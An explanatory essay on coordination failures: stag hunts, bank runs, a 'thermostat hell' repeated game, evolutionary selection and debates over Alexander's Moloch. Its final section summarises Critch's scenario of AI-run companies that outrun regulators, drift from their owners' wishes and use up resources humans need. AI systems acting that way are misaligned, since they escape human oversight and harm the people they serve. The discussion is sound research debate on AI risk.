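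This is because the two countries' combined payoff rises with each step as they disarm one after the other, from 2 to 5 to 6. When the two hunters switch to stag one at a time, their total first falls from 6 to 3, then rises to 8. Someone using Pigou's method, which examines one step at a time, would conclude that the hunters should keep chasing hares.

Pigou's remedy can solve a stag hunt if the authorities follow the usual textbook advice and measure the harm at the efficient outcome instead of the current one. When both hunt stag, a hunter who leaves lowers the other's payoff by 4. With a flat charge of 4 on hares, a hare is worth −1, which is less than the 0 from waiting alone for a stag, so both hunters would choose stag and nobody would pay the charge. Any charge above 3 would work. But to set the charge this way, the authorities have to know that a better equilibrium exists. If they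 based it on the damage actually occurring, it would stay at zero for as long as both hunters chased hares.

The zero also depends on the stag hunt's particular payoffs. In the arms game with two equilibria, a country that disarms at the bad equilibrium raises its neighbour's payoff from 1 to 2, so the tax would be 1, just enough to make the country indifferent about disarming. On the lake with the restaurant bonus, the first farm to install a filter loses $299 and benefits the others by $999, so an ordinary Pigouvian tax would be more than enough to make installing it worthwhile. A coordination failure can thus come with a large externality at the margin, a small one or none, but all these cases have a second, better equilibrium.

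### Why spillovers are not enough

Cooper and John used calculus to show what each ingredient of their model does. Each player raises its own effort until a little more would bring it no further gain, ignoring the effect on everyone else. If that effect isn't zero at the equilibrium, a small change in effort by all the players together would make everyone better off, so the equilibrium is inefficient. This is a more general form of Pigou's argument, and it holds even if there is only one equilibrium.

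Cooper and John's graph shows why several equilibria require strong complementarity. It plots a player's best effort against everyone else's effort. An equilibrium is a point where the two are equal, so the curve crosses the 45-degree line there. A curve that is flat, falling or always rising less steeply than the line can cross it only once. If the curve is steeper than the line at a crossing, there must be other equilibria, and the one at that crossing is an unstable tipping point, where a small push in either direction moves the group towards a different equilibrium.

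On Alexander's lake, a farm that filters loses $299 on balance, however many others filter, so there is a spillover but no complementarity. On the lake with the restaurant bonus, a farm that filters still loses $299 if any other farm has no filter, but gains $101 if all the others have one.

Complementarity can amplify a change even when it is too weak to create a second equilibrium. In one of Cooper and John's examples, two sectors of an economy buy each other's products, and each expands by half as much as the other does. An outside boost to demand then raises output by twice its direct effect, although the sectors' reaction lines cross only once, so there is only one equilibrium. Similarly, an arms race between two countries doesn't prove that they are stuck at the worse of two equilibria, because they may be approaching their only one.

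Having several equilibria does not always mean there is a coordination failure. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but neither is better than the other.

Cooper and John also discuss an example from a 1983 paper by the economist John Bryant. It resembles a stag hunt with many levels of effort, in which output per head equals the lowest effort that anyone puts in. If everyone puts in the same modest effort, one person who works harder wastes the extra work and benefits nobody else. Any level of effort up to some maximum is therefore an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and below the maximum, working a little harder alone again has no external benefit.

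### Bank runs

A bank lets its depositors withdraw at any time but lends their money out for years. This mismatch causes trouble when too many people want their money at once (Diamond 2007, *Banks and Liquidity Creation*). The standard model of the problem comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 1983).

A hundred people deposit $100 each, and the bank invests the $10,000 in a project that doubles the money in two years. If the bank ends the project after one year, it gets back only what it invested. Twenty-five of the depositors will need their money after one year, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $120 to anyone who withdraws after one year, and those who wait will share whatever is left after two. The deposit is a kind of insurance, since someone who had invested alone and needed the money early would get only $100.

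If only those 25 people withdraw early, the bank pays them $3,000, and the remaining $7,000 grows to $14,000, or about $187 for each of the other 75. Waiting is clearly better for anyone who doesn't need the money early. But if everybody else withdraws after a year, the bank can pay only 83 people in full, and anyone who waited would get nothing. Waiting pays more than withdrawing as long as no more than 66 people withdraw. So the depositors have one equilibrium in which only those who need their money withdraw early and another in which everyone does. In the run, they get $100 each on average but can't be sure of getting anything, and they would have been better off without the bank.

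Almost any event can start a run in this model if people take it as a signal that others will withdraw. Diamond and Dybvig mention a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots. An older theory, which they trace to the economist Irving Fisher, holds that depositors run because the bank's assets have lost value and no longer cover its debts. The queue outside the bank looks the same in both cases, but when the assets have lost value, a depositor gains by withdrawing early whatever the others do, and calming everyone down would not restore the missing money.

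A tax on withdrawals would be a clumsy remedy. When everyone else is running, a depositor who doesn't withdraw leaves about $100 for the people in the queue, so the tax would be about $100. It would also fall on the 25 people who need their money early, who are the reason for having the bank.

Diamond and Dybvig analysed two better remedies. The bank can announce that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals. In the example, any limit from 25 to 66 would guarantee at least $122 to those who wait, so they would have no reason to run and the bank would never have to stop paying. This works well only if the bank knows how many people will need money, since otherwise it may turn some of them away. Alternatively, the government can insure the deposits. If depositors believe the promise, they don't run, and when the number of early withdrawals is predictable, the government never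 has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig contrasted insurance with "common tax and subsidy schemes", because it removes a bad equilibrium instead of shifting an existing one. They also expected insurance to need accompanying regulation, since bank managers might take more risks with insured money.

### The country of electric shocks

In Alexander's imaginary country, every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving himself strong electric shocks. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the others must unite to kill him. Everyone hates the system but obeys it. Second Renaissance calls this "precisely a classic prisoner-dilemma example".

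The case of citizens who face shocks or death isn't a social dilemma, as a table of one citizen's payoffs shows. In the table, a day of shocks is worth −1, death −100 and a normal day 0.

| | The others obey | The others refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Obey** | −1 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | −100 | 0 |

Obeying is the better choice only if the others obey, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better in both columns. If the others all stopped, nobody would gain by continuing to shock himself. The table has the same structure as a stag hunt, with refusing as hunting the stag and obeying as hunting the hare, except that refusing alone is much worse than hunting the stag alone. A citizen should refuse only if he is more than 99% sure that the others will too.

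The killings also need explaining, because punishing people is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish offenders provide a public good, and others can take advantage of them by obeying the rules but leaving the punishment to somebody else. That would be a social dilemma, and it might bring the system down. Alexander's country avoids it by treating failure to punish as an offence. Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argued in 1992 that such punishment can stabilise cooperation "or anything else", including customs that benefit nobody.

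A tax at the margin would be as useless here as in the stag hunt. If one citizen privately resolves never to take part in a killing, there are still more than enough others to kill an offender, so his decision makes nobody safer. Each citizen's loyalty adds no harm given everyone else's, even though their combined loyalty causes the problem.

Nintil thinks the shock country's system would soon collapse. Over dinner, someone tells his family that the rules are nonsense. They agree, and none of them is willing to kill a relative, so they all stop the shocks. They then talk to friends one at a time until the whole country has stopped. This argument works only because the shock country isn't a prisoner's dilemma, although that is how Nintil describes Alexander's scenarios in general. Finding out what others think can be enough to end the shocks, whereas in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma,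 self-interested players are still better off defecting after they find out that everyone would prefer cooperation.

But it may take a lot of luck. If each conversation carries a 1% risk of reaching an informer, the chance that none of the first hundred does is only about 37%. Nintil concedes that the system would hold if the citizens had no ties of family or friendship, and that it might hold in sects or in countries like North Korea, where the authorities control what people know.

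### The thermostat hell

The shock country depends on the threat of death. In 2023, the researcher Jessica Taylor published a game that gets a similar result with much weaker threats. A later post, *Explaining “Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems”*, explains the reasoning more clearly. In the game, a hundred prisoners each have a dial they can set from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everyone wants it as low as possible.

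If the prisoners play only once, the game is neither a social dilemma nor a coordination failure. A prisoner who turns the dial down from 99 to 30 lowers the average by 0.69 degrees, whatever the others do. Everyone therefore sets 30, which is also the best outcome for the group. The externality is large, because each of the other 99 prisoners gets the same 0.69 degrees of relief, but the choice that helps them is also the one that serves the prisoner's own interest.

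Repetition changes this. The folk theorems, so called because game theorists knew them in the 1950s but published them only later, deal with games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Roughly, they say that if the players are patient enough, almost any average payoff can be an equilibrium as long as it is feasible and gives every player more than they could secure with all the others working against them. In this game, the worst that the others can do to a prisoner is to set their dials to 100. The prisoner can still set 30, which makes the average

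(99 × 100 + 30) / 100 = 99.3.

No equilibrium can therefore be hotter than 99.3 degrees on average, but 99 is possible. In one such equilibrium, everyone sets 99, and if anyone deviates, all the others set 100 forever. A prisoner who deviates does best to set 30, which lowers the temperature to 98.31 for one round but raises it to 99.3 in every round after that.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the prisoner cares about the future. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a prisoner gives to the next round compared with the present one. Deviating doesn't pay if

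(1 − δ) × 98.31 + δ × 99.3 ≥ 99,

which means that δ must be at least 0.69/0.99, or about 0.70. For a target temperature of x degrees, the same calculation gives a minimum of (x − 30) / (99 × (100 − x)).

Many readers of the explanation found the result absurd. The simplest objection is that two prisoners could do better by changing their settings together. If both set 30 for good while the other 98 punish them by setting 100, the average is 98.6, which is better than 99. This doesn't contradict the result, because a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one player can make alone.

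This objection is strong against 99 degrees but weak against milder temperatures, as the table shows. The last column gives the smallest group that would be better off setting 30 forever, even if everyone else set 100.

| Target temperature | Minimum δ | Group that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004 | 72 prisoners |
| 80 | 0.025 | 29 prisoners |
| 95 | 0.13 | 8 prisoners |
| 99 | 0.70 | 2 prisoners |

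At 80 degrees, even very impatient prisoners would comply, and 29 of them would have to rebel at the same time. The extreme version of the story is the least stable, and a milder but still terrible version would be much harder to leave.

Another objection is that nobody would carry out the punishment. Once a prisoner has deviated, the temperature will stay near 100 whatever any one punisher does, so each punisher would be better off setting 30 too. Such an equilibrium is not *subgame perfect*, because it relies on a threat that the players would not want to carry out. A commenter on the explanation argued that the 99.3 limit rules out any credible version.

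Shorter punishments avoid this problem. Suppose whenever someone sets a dial below the agreed temperature, everyone sets 100 in the next round only, and they return to 99 if all of them comply. A prisoner who sets 30 in an ordinary round lowers the temperature by 0.69 degrees now but raises it by 1 degree in the next round. Setting 30 during the punishment lowers the temperature by 0.70 degrees now but extends the punishment by a round, which again raises the next round's temperature by 1 degree. If δ is at least 0.70, neither is worthwhile, so everyone is willing to punish. The temperature reaches 100 for a round, but the 99.3 limit applies to the average over time, which can stay within the limit if the temperature then returns to 99.

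The short punishment doesn't make the equilibrium likely. Another commenter programmed a simulation in which agents could always set 30, always set 100, follow the hell strategy or choose at random. They occasionally changed strategy and tended to pick one that had done well. In all ten runs, every agent ended up setting 30 within 10,000 steps. But the agents started with random strategies, so the simulation tested whether they would get into hell, not whether they would get out. When someone asked how long the agents would take to escape if they all began in hell or at 80 degrees, the programmer explained which line of code to change but gave no result.

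The commenters' most plausible explanation for how such a custom could start is that it was once useful. Perhaps the prison used to be freezing, so people had good reason to punish anyone who turned the heat down, and the rule remained after the prison warmed up. Heavily enforced taboos may sometimes persist this way, particularly if people can be punished just for discussing them.

### When a dilemma repeats

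Repetition can also improve matters. Suppose the original arms game repeats and each country cooperates until the other defects, after which it defects for ever. Defecting now brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, compared with a steady 3. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

3 ≥ (1 − δ) × 5 + δ × 1,

which holds when δ is at least 1/2. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium too. A pair of patient countries that keep arming every year are thus in a strict coordination failure, even though each year by itself is a prisoner's dilemma.

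The table shows the average payoffs when δ is 0.9 and each country chooses once and for all between this conditional strategy and constant defection.

| | Column cooperates conditionally | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates conditionally** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| **Row always defects** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

This is a kind of low-risk stag hunt. A country that tries to cooperate loses 0.1 if the other doesn't and gains an extra 1.6 if it does, so trying is worthwhile if the other country has more than about a 6% chance of cooperating.

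The AI researcher Abram Demski argues in the LessWrong post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are really stag hunts, and that in practice most of those are problems of choosing among several good equilibria when people prefer different ones. For example, two countries may both want an arms treaty, but one would rather limit missiles and the other submarines.

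Demski's "most" is hard to check, because it depends on how often people in real dilemmas meet again and can see what the others did. A stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma also differ in a way the tables don't show. A hunter who expects the others to stay has no reason to leave. A country in the repeated arms game would still gain by cheating this year, and only the threat of its neighbour's response next year deters it. If the neighbour couldn't detect the cheating, the good equilibrium would disappear.

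### One framework for everything

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, tries to fit overgrazing, arms races, bank runs, long working hours and AI development into a single framework. A situation is a "structural tragedy" in Dasdan's sense if it meets five conditions:

1. Several independent actors make the decisions.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
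3. Seeking an advantage pays more whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Obstacles such as poor monitoring or the lack of an authority make an agreement hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions are Dawes's definition of a social dilemma. Dasdan proves that together they make universal defection the only equilibrium, and that for identical actors no other conditions can produce a single bad equilibrium of this kind. Structural tragedies therefore exclude cases in which the better outcome is also an equilibrium, such as stag hunts and the bank runs that Diamond and Dybvig described.

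Dasdan nonetheless lists bank runs among the standard examples. In a note in the November 2026 version, Dasdan concedes that withdrawing is a depositor's best choice only if others are likely to withdraw, and that an arms race can also take the form of a stag hunt, but still treats both as having the same structure as the other examples.

The inconsistency matters more when Dasdan combines the scores. Dasdan grades each condition as low, medium, high or extreme, worth 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 points, and takes the geometric mean of the five grades as a "Tragedy Index". Bank runs score 1,000, the same as climate change and nuclear rivalry. Dasdan gets this result by replacing the third condition with a looser one, the strength of the incentive to defect when others defect. Under the original condition, a bank run would be graded "absent", which is worth zero points, and a single zero makes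 the whole index zero.

Dasdan presents the index as a rough guide and warns that a positive score doesn't establish that defection is dominant. The score therefore leaves out the most useful fact about each problem, which is whether each actor gains by defecting whatever the others do. A believable promise of insurance can end a bank run by changing what depositors expect of one another. On Dasdan's account of climate change, a country gains by polluting whatever it expects of the others, so reassurance alone would not help. Governing AI gets the highest score, 3,981, although Dasdan now allows that it too may be an assurance problem, another name for a stag hunt.

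The fifth condition fits the repeated games better. Dasdan calculates when the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if cheating sometimes goes unnoticed. In the repeated arms game, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 if a country always discovers its neighbour's cheating. If it discovers cheating only one time in four, the minimum rises to 0.8. Better monitoring can therefore turn a social dilemma into a coordination problem without changing what anyone gains by cheating once.

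Dasdan's latest version also corrects an earlier claim that the third and fourth conditions are necessary in every game. A small example in the paper shows that they may be unnecessary when the actors differ.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Column gains by defecting whatever Row does. Row would cooperate if Column did, but Column won't, so both defect, and this is the only equilibrium. The outcome is neither a social dilemma in Dawes's sense, because Row would not be tempted to defect against a cooperator, nor a strict coordination failure, because there is no better equilibrium. Reassuring Row would not help, because Column would still defect. But if Column's payoff from defecting alone fell from 4 to 2, mutual cooperation would become an equilibrium and the game would be a stag hunt, even though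 Row's payoffs had not changed.

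## Is being driven out by competitors a separate mechanism?

Being driven out by competitors is a different mechanism from responding to bad incentives, although both require people to affect one another. In a social dilemma, people give up something they value because they benefit individually from doing so. Under selection, a value can disappear without anyone giving it up, because people whose values put them at a disadvantage leave fewer successors than people who never held those values.

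In Alexander's rat story, foragers begin to displace artists once the population reaches ten thousand, the most the island can feed. A sect of cannibals could take over in the same way if cannibalism gave it an edge, while a sect that limits itself to two children per couple dies out. If the artists would rather die young than stop making art, each is choosing correctly by its own standards and none is tempted to switch, but the island still ends up without art.

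A rat descended from fifty generations of foragers may have no interest in art, and so no wish to leave its situation. The rats that would have objected are gone, so this case fits poorly with the usual idea of a trap as an outcome that nobody inside it wants.

### The evolutionary prisoner's dilemma

Jonah Wilberg, in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas* (2025), argues that Alexander's two summaries describe a process of this kind, not collective action problems in general. Wilberg's model comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed in the 1970s. Individuals in these models don't choose a strategy; they inherit one and pass it on to their offspring. In Wilberg's version, each member of a very large population is a cooperator or a defector for life. They meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma once, and leave offspring in proportion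 to their payoffs.

Suppose the two types start in equal numbers, with the payoffs from the original arms game. A cooperator gets 3 from half of its possible partners and 0 from the other half, for an average of 1.5. A defector gets 5 or 1, for an average of 3. Each defector therefore leaves twice as many offspring as each cooperator, and cooperators make up a third of the next generation. Their share falls to 18%, 6% and 1% over the following three generations.

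The general rule is the *replicator equation*: a type's share grows at a rate equal to the share itself times the gap between the type's payoff and the population's average payoff. If x is the cooperators' share, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Putting these into the rule gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so the cooperators' share falls towards zero from any mixed start, even one with 99% cooperators. The population's average payoff, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 3 to 1 along the way. Defectors earn almost 5 each when they first appear, but as they run out of cooperators to exploit, their payoff falls to 1, a third of what everyone earned before there were any defectors.

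Wilberg thinks the rats, the sweatshops and cancer are the three of Alexander's examples that fit this model closely. In each, a type that holds back becomes rarer because another type outcompetes it. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma does not fit, because nobody in it dies out. The dollar auction does not fit either, because the bidders lose money but nobody replaces them. Wilberg doubts that any single model could cover the whole list. But Alexander returns to the rats and the cancer cells later in his essay to explain why the winners of such a competition would not leave even a small reserve for other values.

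The spread of farming is arguably another example, though Wilberg doesn't cite it as one. If farmers were more numerous and better at taking land, farming could have spread even if every forager preferred foraging and none took up farming.

Nintil objects that cancer isn't a trap, because a cell doesn't decide to defect but divides because of a molecular error. That is a good objection if traps require choice, but if they require only selection, the absence of choice makes cancer one of the purest examples. Cancer also shows selection working in two directions at once. The cells that divide fastest take over within a body, but they usually die with it, and animals that are better at suppressing tumours leave more offspring.

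### Does selection need an externality?

Critics who regard traps as externalities can point out that in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma, as in the ordinary one, a defector harms its partner in every encounter without compensating it. A short calculation shows that selection would not have made this population poorer without this uncompensated harm.

Suppose each type has a fixed payoff that doesn't depend on who else is in the population. The replicator equation then implies that the average payoff rises at a rate equal to the variance of payoffs in the population. For example, if half the individuals earn 1 and half earn 3, the average is 2 and it initially rises at a rate of 1. A variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. Selection can therefore reduce the average payoff only if some individuals' types affect what others earn. This is the evolutionary counterpart of the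 earlier proof that a trap requires interdependence.

However, "payoff" in the replicator equation means whatever makes a type multiply, which need not be what makes life good. Suppose forager rats raise 1% more surviving offspring than artist rats but enjoy their lives half as much. As foragers take over, the average number of offspring rises, as calculated, but average happiness falls.

Even in this case, art disappears only if the rats affect one another. If the island could feed any number of rats, artists who multiplied more slowly than foragers would become a shrinking share of the population, but their number could still grow every year. They die out because the island can feed only ten thousand rats, so each additional forager takes an artist's place. The replicator equation describes only shares of the population, so it can't be used to tell whether a group is dying out or just growing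 more slowly than its neighbours.

So selection still fits the broad definition of an externality, but it changes the explanation. A fish farmer disconnects his filter because he gains by doing so. Art disappeared from the island because people without it left more descendants, and the incentives may have favored keeping it. Convincing the artists that art is worth keeping would not help, since they already believe it.

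The sweatshops are a weaker case than the rats because the harm comes through prices, and Wilberg's model leaves out the customers who gain. The same equation could describe steamships replacing sailing ships, which few people would call a trap. Alexander defines fit companies as those that make customers want to buy from them. Whether the result is bad on balance depends on how much workers lose and customers gain, and the bankruptcy of generous firms doesn't show either amount. Owners also usually survive bankruptcy and can start another business or take a job, so competition eliminates a way of running a firm rather than the person who ran it.

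### When like meets like

Wilberg's model is bleak partly because individuals meet at random. In *assortment*, like meets like more often than chance would produce. Suppose that an individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. The cooperators' share then changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[2r − (1 − r)(1 + x)],

which is the earlier formula if r is zero.

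Two thresholds for r determine whether a few newcomers can spread in a population of the other type. A rare cooperator among defectors earns 3 when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3r, while the defectors earn 1. Cooperators can therefore invade if r is above 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators earns 1 when it meets another defector and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4r, while the cooperators earn 3. Defectors therefore can't spread if r is above 1/2. Both types survive when r is between 1/3 and 1/2.

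| Extra chance of meeting one's own type (r) | Cooperators in the long run | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | 0% | 1 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 0.45 | 64% | 2.4 |
| 1/2 or more | 100% | 3 |

Biologists know a simpler version of this result as Hamilton's rule, which W. D. Hamilton used to explain why animals help their relatives. If the helper loses c and its partner gains b, natural selection favours helping when rb is greater than c. Relatives have a high r because they are likely to carry the same genes, but r can also be high when neighbours stay put or people choose their partners by reputation.

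Repetition also changes the result. If individuals multiply according to their average payoffs in the repeated arms game with a discount factor of 0.9, conditional cooperators take over once they make up more than 1/17 of the population. This threshold, about 6%, is the same as for two countries, because the chance of meeting a cooperator at random equals the cooperators' share. Below that share, a handful of conditional cooperators can still invade if the assortment r is above 1/21, or just under 5%.

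Networks can have a similar effect. When individuals interact only with their neighbours, cooperators form clusters, and only those at the edge interact with defectors. In one standard model, each cooperator loses some of its own payoff for every neighbour it helps, and selection favours cooperation if the benefit to a neighbour is greater than that loss multiplied by the number of neighbours.

In a comment on the original post, Wilberg agreed that memory of past games and spatial structure can each prevent the collapse. In a February 2026 follow-up, Wilberg examined iteration, networks and partner choice, and presented decline and cooperation as two possible outcomes of the same system. The practical advice there includes building long-term relationships, keeping reliable records of people's past behavior, and making sure people can leave a bad partner.

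But partner choice works only if cooperators can keep most of the benefits among themselves. On Alexander's lake they can't, because all the farms share the same water. Repeated dealings could still help if farmers punished polluters in some other way, for instance by refusing to trade with them.

Having more than one lake makes a difference. Suppose two lakes have a thousand farms each, and 900 farms filter on the first lake but only 100 do on the second.

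| | Farms that filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lake | 900 | $600 | $900 |
| Second lake | 100 | −$200 | $100 |

On each lake, a farm without a filter earns $300 more than one with a filter. But across both lakes, farms with filters average $520 and farms without them average $180, because most farms with filters are on the cleaner lake. If profits from the first lake paid for stocking new lakes with the same mix of farms, filtering could spread overall even while the share of farms with filters fell on every lake. Biologists call this *multi-level selection*. In *Research Call Friday 31st Oct*, a set of notes on Moloch and evolutionary game theory, Rufus considers it a strong reason to expect cooperation, if one counts culture as well as genes.

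The effect lasts only if the lakes stay different. If new lakes appear too slowly, or if farmers from the second lake move to the first, the filters eventually disappear everywhere. The effect also requires more than one lake, because a single lake has no others to outgrow.

### Why is there any art left?

Many values survive even though they put people at a competitive disadvantage, which is hard to explain if competition removes all such values. In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), Zvi Mowshowitz goes through Alexander's examples and finds that most real cases turn out better than Alexander's essay suggests. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage. Many families spend a reasonable amount on housing, foragers never completely died out, and scientists are working together to improve their statistics. Governments hand out corporate welfare, but rarely most of a country's resources.

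In the sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Mowshowitz argues more formally that perfect competition would destroy everything except what competitors need to win. Since many other valuable things exist, he concludes that competition isn't perfect. In economics, perfect competition requires conditions that few markets come close to meeting, including identical products, full information, free entry and exit, and many buyers and sellers. A firm with a slightly better product or more loyal customers has some room to treat its workers well.

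This is a good argument against the belief that everything must already be terrible, but a weaker one against Alexander, who already treats science and Congress as cases of milder competition. Selection also takes time. If foragers leave 1% more surviving offspring per generation than artists, it takes about 920 generations for the artists' share to fall from 99% to 1%. A visitor to the island in generation 200 would find plenty of art and might wrongly conclude that it would survive.

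Mowshowitz has another argument that doesn't depend on how far the process has gone. People who sacrifice everything to compete have nothing left for emergencies. They stop maintaining what they own and raising the next generation, and then some new threat ruins them. Suppose a community without reserves grows by 10% in nine years out of ten but loses 70% of its people in the tenth. Over the decade it shrinks by 29%. A more cautious community that grows by only 5% in the good years and loses 10% in the bad one grows by 40%. If this pattern continues, the first community eventually dies out, even though it grows faster in most years. Selection can thus favour spare resources, but only as far as they help people survive, so it gives no special protection to art.

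Nintil argues that Alexander's mistake is to treat people as entirely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would nearly be enough. Whether it would be depends on the game. In the original arms game, a country would have to give its neighbour's payoff two-thirds as much weight as its own to prefer cooperating when the neighbour cooperates. In the lake example, a farmer who runs a filter gives up $299 and saves the others $999, so he would have to value each dollar they save at about 30 cents of his own. A weight of 5% is far too little in either case, though it could be enough where a small sacrifice helps a great many people.

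Wilberg's model suggests a further difficulty. Caring about others changes what people choose, but not how much money or food those choices bring them. If generous people cooperate and do worse as a result, selection makes them rarer, whatever their reasons for cooperating. A campaign that converted half of the defectors would only postpone the decline. Unselfishness lasts only if it brings some advantage, as it does when generous people find one another or others punish cheats.

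Nintil's best argument is that markets are unlike biological evolution because people can anticipate what will happen. Companies plan, copy one another and sometimes agree to stop competing. In 2000, the two companies that became PayPal merged after competing so hard that many staff worked a hundred hours a week. Such foresight can interrupt selection, but copying can also speed it up. If managers imitate whichever firm is most profitable, a harsh practice can spread through an industry in a few years without any bankruptcies. That case lies between choice and selection, because the managers choose what to copy but may not have worked out the consequences.

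Alexander's explanation for why things are not worse relies heavily on spare resources, or slack. He compares the present to the time after a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, when there is briefly more food than the animals there can eat. They multiply until the food is gone, and then they are hungry again. The comparison comes from the Malthusian trap, named after Thomas Malthus. The history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* gives a simplified version of his argument, in which food supplies grow only linearly while population grows exponentially, so people must eventually run short.

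But Malthus's argument depends on people having more children when they can afford to. People in rich countries now have fewer, and in many of those countries too few to replace the population. The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes, replies that selection favors groups that grow faster. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community in North America, have grown much faster than the people around them. Hanson expects such groups to eventually outgrow the economy and push incomes back to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

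The arithmetic supports Hanson if nothing else changes. A group that starts as one person in a thousand and grows by 3% a year would match the rest of the population in size after about 234 years, if the rest stayed constant. But this growth depends on children keeping their parents' way of life. A group growing at that rate roughly doubles every 25 years, so it would stop growing if a little more than half of each generation left. Cultures are much easier to leave than species, which makes any forecast over centuries very uncertain.

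Wilberg defends Alexander by arguing that present-day cooperation proves little unless critics can show that slack isn't responsible for it. It is fair to ask whether fossil fuels have let people be nicer than competition would otherwise allow. But if every good thing counts as a product of slack, no observation could count against the theory. Older societies provide a better test. Mowshowitz notes that people had many things worth valuing before they escaped the Malthusian trap, and the villagers of Törbel managed their pasture for centuries without modern wealth, so slack can't be the only thing that has kept competition in check.

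Neither side has much evidence about the distant future. Mowshowitz accepts that with advanced and unchanging technology, shocks might stop and competition might become nearly perfect. In such a world, someone who was both a worker and a customer would benefit little from low prices because they would have nothing left to spend.

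## Can AI systems that each serve their owners still fail together?

AI systems that each serve their owners can still fail together, because the owners' interests may conflict. If the two countries in the arms game hand their decisions to perfectly obedient AI systems, each system will choose the large army, and both countries will end up with 1 instead of 3. Hardly anyone in AI safety disputes this, but people disagree about whether such conflicts could cause a catastrophe by themselves, or only if the AI systems were also failing their owners.

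Researchers call an AI system *aligned* with someone if it tries to do what that person wants. Most work on alignment concerns one system and one person or company.

### The production web

In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. The main story goes like this:

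1. Competing tech companies sell software that can run a business. Managers find that it does nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another. Between them they cover materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, so they no longer need anything from companies outside the group. This group is the "production web".
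3. One of the companies develops a version that can also write software and improve the original program. Within a few years, machines replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous payoffs.
4. Goods become very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose track of them. Antitrust law looks at whether consumers benefit, so it is hard to make a legal case against them.
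5. People eventually realise that the companies are not working for humanity's long-term good, but by then everyone depends on them and nobody can stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending is always the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the rest follow them. A faster version, nearly over by the second year, starts with trading software that a company releases to promote its digital currency.

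Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to continue to the same outcome regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition sustains the process by rewarding faster production, whoever achieves it. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might therefore not change the outcome.

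Alexander's lake has both properties too. If Steve reconnects his filter, the other farmers still gain by disconnecting theirs, and it makes no difference who goes first. So the concept describes something the older models already contain, although economists rarely name it. Critch doesn't claim otherwise, and he lists *Meditations on Moloch* among earlier writing on the theme.

### Are the companies simply misaligned?

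In the comments on the post, the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that the software in these stories is misaligned in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't serve its owners. Christiano asked when a company working for its shareholders would stop benefiting them. He argued that such a company would automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but would then hand the proceeds to its shareholders. If drinking water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water for them as to secure electricity for its factories. The story also describes the companies' real objectives as large, opaque networks of parameters tuned in training for productive business practices. To Christiano, this sounded like a plain statement that the companies were misaligned.

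Critch replied that the problem starts with the boards of directors. At first, an automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them, even though the system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. Each board wants the others to keep their meetings, but none wants to be the only one that does. Critch called this a failure of bargaining. He also described the companies' pursuit of profit as a tragedy of the commons caused by a failure to agree on something better. "Social dilemma" would be more exact, because the boards aren't using up a shared stock, but with either term Critch is placing the problem in an existing category.

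He also objected to treating alignment as a matter of yes or no, pointing out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If a system preserved 99.99% of what its owners wanted at each of a million steps, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would be left. But the losses compound only if nothing corrects them, and an aligned system would presumably notice the drift and try to reverse it.

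Christiano was not persuaded. He sees a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting away from what they really want as a standard example of misalignment. A system isn't serving its owners if they have to check on it every day to stop it from keeping their property.

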